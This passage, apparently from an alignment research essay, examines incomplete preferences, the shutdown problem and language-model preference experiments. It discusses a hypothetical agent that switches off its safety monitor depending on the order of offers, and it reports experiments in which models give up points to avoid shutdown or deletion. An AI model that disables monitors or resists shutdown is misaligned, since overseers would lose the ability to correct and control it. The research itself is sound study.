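Petersen's limit on trammelling applies when the options fall into classes and the agent ranks each option against the others in its class but against none outside it. At least one option from each class then stays free of trammelling, however many choices the agent faces. Thornley's shutdown design meets this condition because each class contains the futures of one length. The maintenance agent doesn't meet it, because it prefers both A+ and B to (5, 4) but has a gap between A+ and B, so its options can't be sorted into such classes.

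Another of Petersen's results requires only that preferences be transitive, but it protects only choices among options that no other option beats. The maintenance agent's scales are open-ended, so every option it has is beaten by some other. So neither result guarantees that a particular gap in its preferences will last if better options keep turning up. Petersen recognises that the practical question is whether the gaps that matter will disappear.

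Thornley gives a separate reason for optimism about shutdown in the discussion of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Suppose leaving the button alone yields 1 unit of utility if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, while blocking it yields 0 and 2 respectively but makes a late shutdown much more likely. Thornley would train the agent to prefer leaving the button alone, since that does better whether shutdown comes early or late. Trammelling can turn gaps into preferences, but it can't reverse an existing preference.

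Trammelling could produce a conflict here only if the agent gave some futures a probability of zero and later decided that they were possible. Thornley expects competent agents not to do this. But an agent that discovers an option it had never represented is in much the same position, so the argument is weakest when the agent encounters something new.

### Whether the completion has only moved to the start

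A sceptic can reply that Petersen's rule completes the agent's preferences at once instead of gradually. The agent starts by picking one of the plans the rule permits, and from then on it acts as though it had a complete ranking that favours this plan. If the plan involves stopping anyone from pressing a shutdown button, it is little reassurance that the agent could have picked another.

Much of this is correct for a single long-lived agent. Wentworth stresses in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that the preferences an agent uses in its decision rule may differ from those its behaviour reveals, and that safety depends on the behaviour. He was still unsure whether Petersen's proposal solved the problem.

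The point is weaker for prediction. If developers restore many copies of the agent to a moment before it picks its plan, some will carry out A and others B, and small improvements to A won't make them all choose it. No complete ranking explains that pattern. Copies saved after the pick will all behave alike, so testing only those copies could miss the gap in the agent's preferences. The plan also settles only the choices it covers, so even a committed agent may remain undecided about an offer it didn't foresee.

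### Whether complete preferences are simpler

Another commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argues that even an agent with infinitely many gaps in its preferences is very close to one with complete preferences, because it lacks only a simple rule for breaking ties, and the choice of rule is unlikely to matter much. If so, we should expect capable systems to end up with complete preferences unless someone takes care to prevent it.

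Such a ranking is available. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* notes that an agent's preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they are Suzumura consistent. A complete ranking is also simpler to build. A maintenance agent that always uses w = 1/2 needs one number, while the original agent needs a range, a check for unanimity, and a record of what it has turned down. If training favours simple systems, this is a reason to expect few unplanned preference gaps.

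But the choice of tie-breaking rule can matter a great deal. From the original six options, an agent that settles on w = 0.4 takes M, while one that settles on w = 0.6 takes A+. A single binding choice can produce the same split. The two agents' programs are almost identical, but their operators would immediately notice that they choose differently.

The objection is also weaker against preference gaps that developers create on purpose. Thornley argues that having no preference between futures of different lengths is a simple condition, and so easier to train than full agreement with human wishes. He adds that agents with this gap will have complete preferences in deployment, where they act as if they couldn't affect when they are shut down. The gap between futures would then determine which complete ranking of actions the agent ends up with.

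### Three sources of pressure

An agent's own reasoning doesn't seem to push it strongly towards complete preferences. Thornley points out that an agent that avoids money pumps by sticking to a plan doesn't need to fill the gaps in those preferences in advance.

But the agent may have no reason to keep its gaps either. As *The shutdown problem* explains, an agent normally resists changes to its preferences because they would lead it to choose things it now disprefers. Filling a gap has no such effect. If the maintenance agent rewrote itself to use only w = 0.6, it would never choose an option it now considers worse than another on the menu.

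Thornley suggests that the shutdown design could keep an agent from rewriting its own preferences, because doing so would use some resources and bring no benefit at any shutdown time. That reasoning wouldn't apply to the maintenance agent, which has a gap between always taking A and tossing a coin between A and B. The two options would stay unranked even if one used slightly more resources.

Training can fill a gap in an agent's preferences whether or not the agent has a reason to fill it. Wentworth and Lorell mention gradient descent as one possible far-sighted optimiser of a short-sighted agent. A training process that penalises missed gains might produce an agent that plans ahead, but it might equally produce one with a fixed ranking. The training score determines how the agent comes to rank the options only if they score differently, which they don't in the case of switching off the monitor.

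Exploitation by others changes an agent's preferences less directly. Losing money to a trader has no effect on them unless the agent learns from the loss or its owners retrain or replace it. Outsiders could also profit without causing the agent a loss. Wentworth and Lorell observe that a third party could arrange the committee's contract and keep a share of the gains. *The shutdown problem* lists as an open question whether other agents could get a shutdownable agent to do undesirable things at very little cost.

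### The order of offers

When an agent has no settled preference between two options, none of the arguments from avoiding losses determines how it should come to rank them. Wentworth and Lorell leave the final ranking to bargaining among the agent's subagents, and the probabilities in their contract depend on which trades are likely to come up. If an agent remembers its refusals, the order of two offers can determine the ranking.

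Suppose the maintenance agent accepts every value from −1 to 1 for switching off its monitor. It therefore has a gap between N = (7, 7) and (7, 7, 1), which is the same plan with the monitor switched off. The agent keeps its current plan unless it prefers the alternative, and it never takes anything worse than a plan it has turned down. Later, delays rule out both plans and leave only a slightly worse version of each.

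| | Starts with N | Starts with (7, 7, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Then offered | (7, 7, 1) | N |
| Turns down | (7, 7, 1) | N |
| Later chooses between (6.9, 6.9) and (6.9, 6.9, 1) | (6.9, 6.9), monitor on | (6.9, 6.9, 1), monitor off |

The two agents have the same preferences and follow the same rules, and neither takes a sure loss, yet one now reliably keeps its monitor running and the other reliably switches it off. Anyone who controls which plan an agent sees first can bring about either result without paying for it.

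## What experiments on language models show

The order of offers can settle an agent's preference only if the agent already has a gap there. In 2025 and 2026, researchers gave millions of choices to language models that nobody had trained to have gaps. Most were looking for values or inconsistency, but some of their experiments come close to the sweetening test because they improved one option step by step while keeping the other fixed.

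### What a series of improvements should show

Suppose an experimenter offers the maintenance agent a choice between B = (4, 10) and versions of A that score 4 on permissions and increasingly high on task success. The table shows the predicted share of choices in which the agent picks A. These predictions are inferences from the definitions of the theories, not experimental findings.

| Agent | (6, 4) | (8, 4) | (10, 4) | (13, 4) | (16, 4) |
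|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences, indifferent at (10, 4) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap, picks at random | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Complete ranking, new weight for each choice | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Inconsistent (one example) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If an agent is indifferent between two options, its choices should shift quickly as one option improves, because the smallest improvement breaks the tie. If its preferences have a gap, its choices should stay the same over a range of improvements. If its ranking keeps changing, its choices should shift gradually, but ordinary noise would have the same effect. If its preferences are inconsistent, improving an option should sometimes make the agent less likely to choose it.

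The steps have to be small, because an experimenter who tried only (6, 4), (10, 4) and (16, 4) would get 0%, 50% and 100% from each of the first three agents and so couldn't tell them apart. The flat stretch must also lie between 0% and 100%, since a curve that stays at either value just shows a strong preference.

Even then, a gap produces a flat stretch only if the agent picks at random within it. If the agent always takes the cautious option there, its choices jump from 0% to 100% when task success reaches 16, as if it had complete preferences. If details of the wording decide each pick, its choices may jump back and forth within the gap and look inconsistent.

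### One utility function and the price of a car

The best-known measurements come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented the pairs in both orders, sampled the answers repeatedly, and fitted one noisy utility function to each model's choices. In this function every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

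Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which equals 50% when the averages are the same.

The utility function predicted the choices of larger models better. Cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. These results are good evidence that the models' choices have a lot of structure, but weaker evidence about completeness, for which Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence as a proxy. An agent that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would get the lowest possible score even though its preferences were complete, while an agent with many gaps in its preferences would get the highest if it always settled each gap the same way.

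On the low-confidence pairs, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever option came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Averaging over the two orders turns such a habit into a 50% split between the options, and the utility functions then predicted held-out choices much better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model uses "always pick A" to express indifference.

Their example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o took the car over $1,000 and took $10,000 over the car, but at $3,000 it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. This is the three-step test that can't distinguish the first three agents in the table. Testing a few more prices would have shown whether GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 or had a gap in its preferences. If it was indifferent, it should have taken $3,100 over the car, whereas with a gap it might have kept answering "A" at $4,000 or even $9,000.

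Another of their experiments did raise a sum in steps, offering models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. But Mazeika and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the answers to find the later sum that a model values as much as $1,000 now. That method assumes a single point of indifference, so a flat stretch in the answers would look like a gentle slope or a poor fit. They also excluded models with inconsistent results from the main analysis, and gaps in preferences could be one cause of the inconsistency.

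A good fit doesn't rule out gaps either, because the fitted function can produce the same choices as a gap. For example, A could have an average utility of 0 and A+ an average of 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, while B has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 20. A+ then beats A nearly every time, while B splits about evenly with both, which is the ice-cream pattern. The function can't reproduce a gap this way if the experimenter also improves B, so a test for gaps should improve both options. For B+ to beat B every time, those two need little noise, and then B can no longer split evenly with both A and A+.

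### Ladders of seven steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test similar to the one in the table on a much wider range of options. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. After checks by people and GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. They then paired every step with the same 30 rival statements and presented each pair 20 times, reversing the order half the time.

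Each pairing of a ladder with a rival gives a curve of seven points. Ajayi and colleagues call a curve monotonic if the chance of choosing the ladder option never falls as the option improves. Across 16 configurations of models, an average of 59.5% of curves were monotonic, ranging from 10.1% for a base model with no further training to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Trouble telling the steps apart doesn't explain the failures very well, because models chose the better step 97.3% of the time when two steps of the same ladder were the only options.

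Letting a model reason before answering usually helped:

| Model | Monotonic curves, reasoning off | Monotonic curves, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Model size mattered less. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, both with and without reasoning, which counts against the view that coherence simply grows with scale.

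The curves contain many reversals. *Incoherent Values?*, an online summary from the researchers' laboratory, MINT, shows one curve for choices between a person's happiness and saving an alligator from death. The happiness increases in steps from "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes to the most intense happiness of the person's life. GLM-4.5-Hybrid became less likely to choose the happiness at two of the six improvements, including the last. The other drop came at the fourth step, the original sentence "A human is happy for ten minutes". The descriptions around it are longer and more vivid, so that drop may be a response to style.

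It is harder to tell whether the curves also contain flat stretches of the relevant kind. Opus 4.6's average curve is notably flat, but Ajayi and colleagues report that in individual pairs, the models' choice rates were mostly near 0% or 100% and seldom near 50%. A flat curve near 0% or 100% means that the model chose the rival at every step or at none. Such a curve counts as monotonic, so some of Opus 4.6's high score may come from rivals that were too strong or too weak to test anything. Consistent with this, Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, 58% compared with an average of 77%.

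In the study, a step counts as indeterminate when the 95% confidence interval for the choice rate includes one half, which with 20 trials means between 6 and 14 choices of the ladder option. A run of indeterminate steps in the middle of a ladder would be a flat stretch. The paper does not report how many steps were indeterminate, so how often such runs occur is unclear, although the scarcity of rates near 50% suggests that they are uncommon.

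The pass mark is also hard for agents with gaps to meet. An agent that tossed a fair coin on every trial at all seven steps would produce a monotonic curve less than once in 500 attempts, because some step would almost always dip below the one before by chance. If it tossed coins at only three neighbouring steps and was consistent elsewhere, it would still fail about three times in four. Low scores could therefore come from either inconsistency or random picking. Random picking probably contributed little in practice, since the experimenters set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time to the same text.

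Ajayi and colleagues treat a reversal as a cycle in which the model prefers A to B, A+ to A, and B to A+. This assumes that each choice reveals a preference. An agent with a preferential gap between B and both versions of A could choose A over B and later B over A+ without going against any preference it has. At temperature 0, its choice in each pair might depend on some quirk of the wording and come out the same all 20 times. Ajayi and colleagues themselves suggest that each comparison may trigger a different response to framing.

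Rewording the whole ladder in ten ways would help to tell these possibilities apart. If GLM-4.5-Hybrid still rejected the greatest happiness at the top step in every version, its choices would be inconsistent in a stable way. If the dip moved between versions, a gap or a vague ranking would describe the model better. The position of the dips would also matter, because a gap allows them only in a middle band, between the steps where the model reliably takes the rival and those where it reliably takes the ladder option.

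Ajayi and colleagues found the fewest monotonic curves in the categories of religion and personal freedom, and the most in "life and species". They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but only eight ladders in these categories remained after the checks: one about religion, three about freedom and four about life and species.

### Threats of growing severity

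*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) reports an earlier stepwise test, in which eight models played a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty of intensity 0 to 10: less computing capacity, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In the sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers collected 50 answers at each intensity.

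Of the 48 combinations of model and theme, 26 showed no meaningful trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, took 3 points under nearly every threat, but gave them up when threatened with deletion at any intensity above 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points until the intensity of deletion reached 5. An agent with complete preferences would be expected to switch this suddenly, at least when intensity rises in such coarse steps.

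Mikaelson and colleagues classed 22 combinations as "unstable", a label for any irregular curve that fits none of their other types. This class could easily include gaps, where a model hovers around 50% across several intensities. Sampling alone would produce small dips in such a model's curve, which would put it in the same class as a model that swung between 0% and 100%. Without those dips, the 50-point jumps on either side of the flat stretch would make it a "binary switch". Sorting the irregular curves by shape would show how many have a flat middle.

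The prompt also told the models that their goal was to maximise points. A model that ignores every threat may just be following that instruction, so its flat curve at 100% isn't evidence that it has no attitude to being shut down.

### Several rankings or one incomplete one

Several rankings might explain a model's choices when a single ranking doesn't. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models (ones whose parameters are public) on four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks called for judgements about which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The other two, on the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes, had correct answers.

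The first test was whether any single ranking plus noise could produce the choices. Choices produced this way satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: an agent that chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, must choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The language models broke this condition far more often than chance allows in nearly every combination of model and task. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

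This result is compatible with gaps. An agent that picks at random across its gaps takes A+ over A every time and A over B half the time. The condition then requires it to take A+ over B every time, but it does so only half the time. The test also assumes that every option has the same kind of noise. Chawla and colleagues present the utility function of Mazeika and colleagues as one of the single-ranking models they reject, but that function gives each outcome its own variance. It can therefore violate the condition too, as it does when it imitates the ice-cream pattern.

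Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture. For each choice, the model draws ranking k with probability πₖ and follows it with some noise, so that the chance of choosing i over j is

Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

Here θᵢₖ is the score of item i in ranking k, αₖ is the chance that the choice is a coin toss, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

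The number of rankings varied widely between models. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 for human answers pooled from many people. The method allowed at most five rankings and reliably recovered up to four in simulations, so 4.89 is best read as several rankings rather than a precise count.

Multiple rankings don't necessarily reflect multiple sets of values. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third among the 50 cities by population, while the main one put it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. The split reflects confusion about a fact, and some of the model's divided judgements about jokes or lives may reflect confusion too.

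A mixture looks a lot like a multi-utility set, since both contain several complete rankings. They differ in how the rankings produce a choice. A mixture selects one at random and obeys it, so the agent always has a definite preference at the moment of choosing. A multi-utility set requires all the rankings to agree, and when they don't, the agent has no preference. Suppose one version of the maintenance agent draws w = 1/3 or w = 2/3 with equal chances before each choice, while another requires both weights to agree and otherwise picks at random:

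| Choice | Mixture | Multi-utility set |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | always | always |
| A over B | half the time | half the time |
| (13, 4) over B | half the time | half the time |
| N− over A | half the time | half the time |
| N− when A and B are both available | never | sometimes |

The two agents behave identically on every pair. The mixture also produces the flat stretch, because with only two rankings nothing changes between the point where the first ranking switches to the improved option and the point where the second does. Chawla and colleagues' data include only pairs, so they can't be used to tell which kind of agent a model is. Menus of three options could distinguish the two agents if they included a compromise like N− (6.9, 6.9), which neither ranking puts first. The last row assumes that the multi-utility agent follows Eliaz and Ok's rule of accepting any unbeaten option.

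Mixtures also differ from multi-utility sets in that their rankings have weights. A ranking with a weight of 1% affects one choice in a hundred in a mixture, but the same ranking can block any preference in a multi-utility set, where weights have no meaning. If a model chose A over B 90% of the time, and other pairs that divided the rankings in the same way split in the same proportion, a mixture would be the simpler explanation.

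Experimenters could also compare several choices within one conversation. If a model draws a ranking once and keeps to it, as it might if it adopts a character throughout the conversation, its answers should all fit one ranking, whereas random picks would not. The experimenter would have to hide the earlier answers from the model, since a model that sees its own answer tends to repeat it. But hiding them might also remove whatever kept the ranking fixed, so it would be hard to run this test without disturbing what it measures.

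### Letting models decline to rank

All these experiments forced a choice. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) instead let models decline to choose. They asked 24 models which of two conflicting values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority. The models could answer with the first value, the second, "equal", or a fourth option covering "it depends" and "cannot decide". Across all pairs of 16 values and five wordings of the question, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%, depending on the model. Some models mostly chose "depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "equal" about 70% of the time.

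So forced choices hide many answers that would otherwise be neutral. When Mahajan and colleagues excluded the neutral answers, a model's ranking of values matched its forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas more closely. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because few definite answers remained.

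The number of neutral answers still doesn't measure the number of gaps in a model's preferences. Privacy and truthfulness are general kinds of consideration, so an agent with complete preferences over particular actions could sensibly answer that it depends on the case. The fourth answer also covers both "it depends" and an inability to decide. The dilemmas are better evidence because they describe particular situations, though a short description leaves a lot out.

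The models also faced no penalty for neutral answers, and the experiment included no control dilemma in which one action was better in every respect, so a trained habit of not taking sides could explain many of the neutral answers. The experimenters did not improve one action slightly and ask again, which would have helped to distinguish "equal" from "cannot decide".

### Completeness as staying on the menu

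*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models chose between investment portfolios with stated returns and risks. Its completeness score doesn't test the completeness axiom, because it is the probability that a model's answer is one of the labels on the menu. A model that always answered "A" or "B" would score 1, even if it chose at random or had a preferential gap between every two portfolios. Most models scored above 0.96 out of 1. The lowest score, 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B, means that the model put about a quarter of its probability on other text, which isn't a preferential gap.

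Buchanan and Foster also offered each model two identical portfolios, a case where indifference is the only sensible attitude. Nine of the twelve models put, on average, more than 95% of their probability on one of the two answer letters. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' claim that a model may keep to one letter when it is indifferent, but it doesn't show that a model does so only then. A model could just as well keep to one letter when it has a preferential gap between the options.

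The study also measures continuity by following a path of portfolios from one worse than a reference portfolio to one better. A model passes if its preference between the reference and the portfolios on the path reverses at some point. All twelve models passed every time, but a model that preferred neither for a long stretch in the middle would also have passed.

For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the network's scores for each possible answer, which determine its choice probabilities, instead of relying on sampled choices. After they corrected for the order of the options, a simple formula in which return counts in an option's favour and risk counts against it explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the score differences. Improvements therefore seem to move the models' scores fairly steadily in this domain, which counts against wide gaps in their preferences. A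 formula that fits closely overall could still miss a small range near the point of balance where improvements don't change the scores, so any remaining gaps should be looked for there.

The estimates also show how noise can be mistaken for a gap in preferences. With the formula's risk term held constant, one extra percentage point of return would move Gemma 4 31B from an even split to choosing the better portfolio 81% of the time. The same improvement would move Llama 3.1 8B only to 51%, and five points would move it to 55%. Llama's choices would barely change, even though its scores rise at a steady rate. Having Llama choose between the improved portfolio and the original would reveal the noise, because it would split almost evenly there too.

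### Recognising a gap in someone else's preferences

A model might be able to recognise that two options are incomparable for someone else without having any gaps in its own preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this ability in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave four models other agents' preferences, some of them incomplete, and asked questions such as whether an agent prefers a to b. Only some of the questions could be answered from the information given.

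The models did much worse on the questions with no answer, and in several settings they almost never identified these questions as unanswerable. When asked to compare two bundles of items, neither of which was better item by item, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when the other bundle had twenty items. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Adding "there is not enough information to decide" to a list of answers helped overall, but in one task it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option for questions that did have an answer.

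These errors concern how models read preferences they are given, so they don't show whether the models' own preferences are complete. They do give a reason to distrust self-reports, because a model that fills gaps in someone else's ranking without saying so may do the same when describing its own. The errors also matter when a system acts for other people. If the company's managers haven't decided how to weigh permissions against finished work, a maintenance agent built on such a model might assume a rule they never chose and treat it as theirs.

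### What a decisive test would need

The six studies of models' own preferences each supply a part of the test, but none combines enough of them to identify a gap.

| Study | Repeats the same choice | Changes one option in steps | Lets the model decline to rank | Uses menus of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | yes | yes, for delayed payments | no | no |
| Ajayi and colleagues | yes, at temperature 0 | seven steps | no | no |
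| Mikaelson and colleagues | yes | eleven steps | no | the same three numbers |
| Chawla and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Mahajan and colleagues | five wordings | no | yes, at no cost | no |
| Buchanan and Foster | yes | yes | no | yes, with an inferior third option |

None of these experiments asked a model to list every option it would accept. The experiments on models trained to be neutral about run length combined repeated choices with sweetening, but the researchers had trained the preferential gap into those models.

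The experiments also use familiar options. Training data includes a great deal about money, cars, moral dilemmas and the shutdown of AI systems, so these results are only indirect evidence about options that a system has never represented. Renaming a familiar option wouldn't make it unfamiliar, because a model can often infer what the new name refers to.

Researchers could create unfamiliar options by controlling the training. They could train several small models, from different random starting points, on choices between options with two scores, while keeping a third feature, s, constant. They could then explain s and offer (7 + x, 7 + x, 1) against N = (7, 7, 0), raising x from −2 to 2 in small steps. They would repeat each choice under many descriptions and let the model defer for a small fee.

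If each model switched sharply at its own value of x, whatever the description, the models would have definite preferences set by chance in training. Pooling their answers would then produce a slope that no single model had, so the researchers would need to analyse each model separately. If the switching point moved with the description, a vague ranking would fit better. If every model switched at exactly x = 0, they might all be ignoring s. A single model would show a gap in its preferences if it split its choices over a range of x, gave something up to defer within that range, and still always took the higher x when both options had s = 1.
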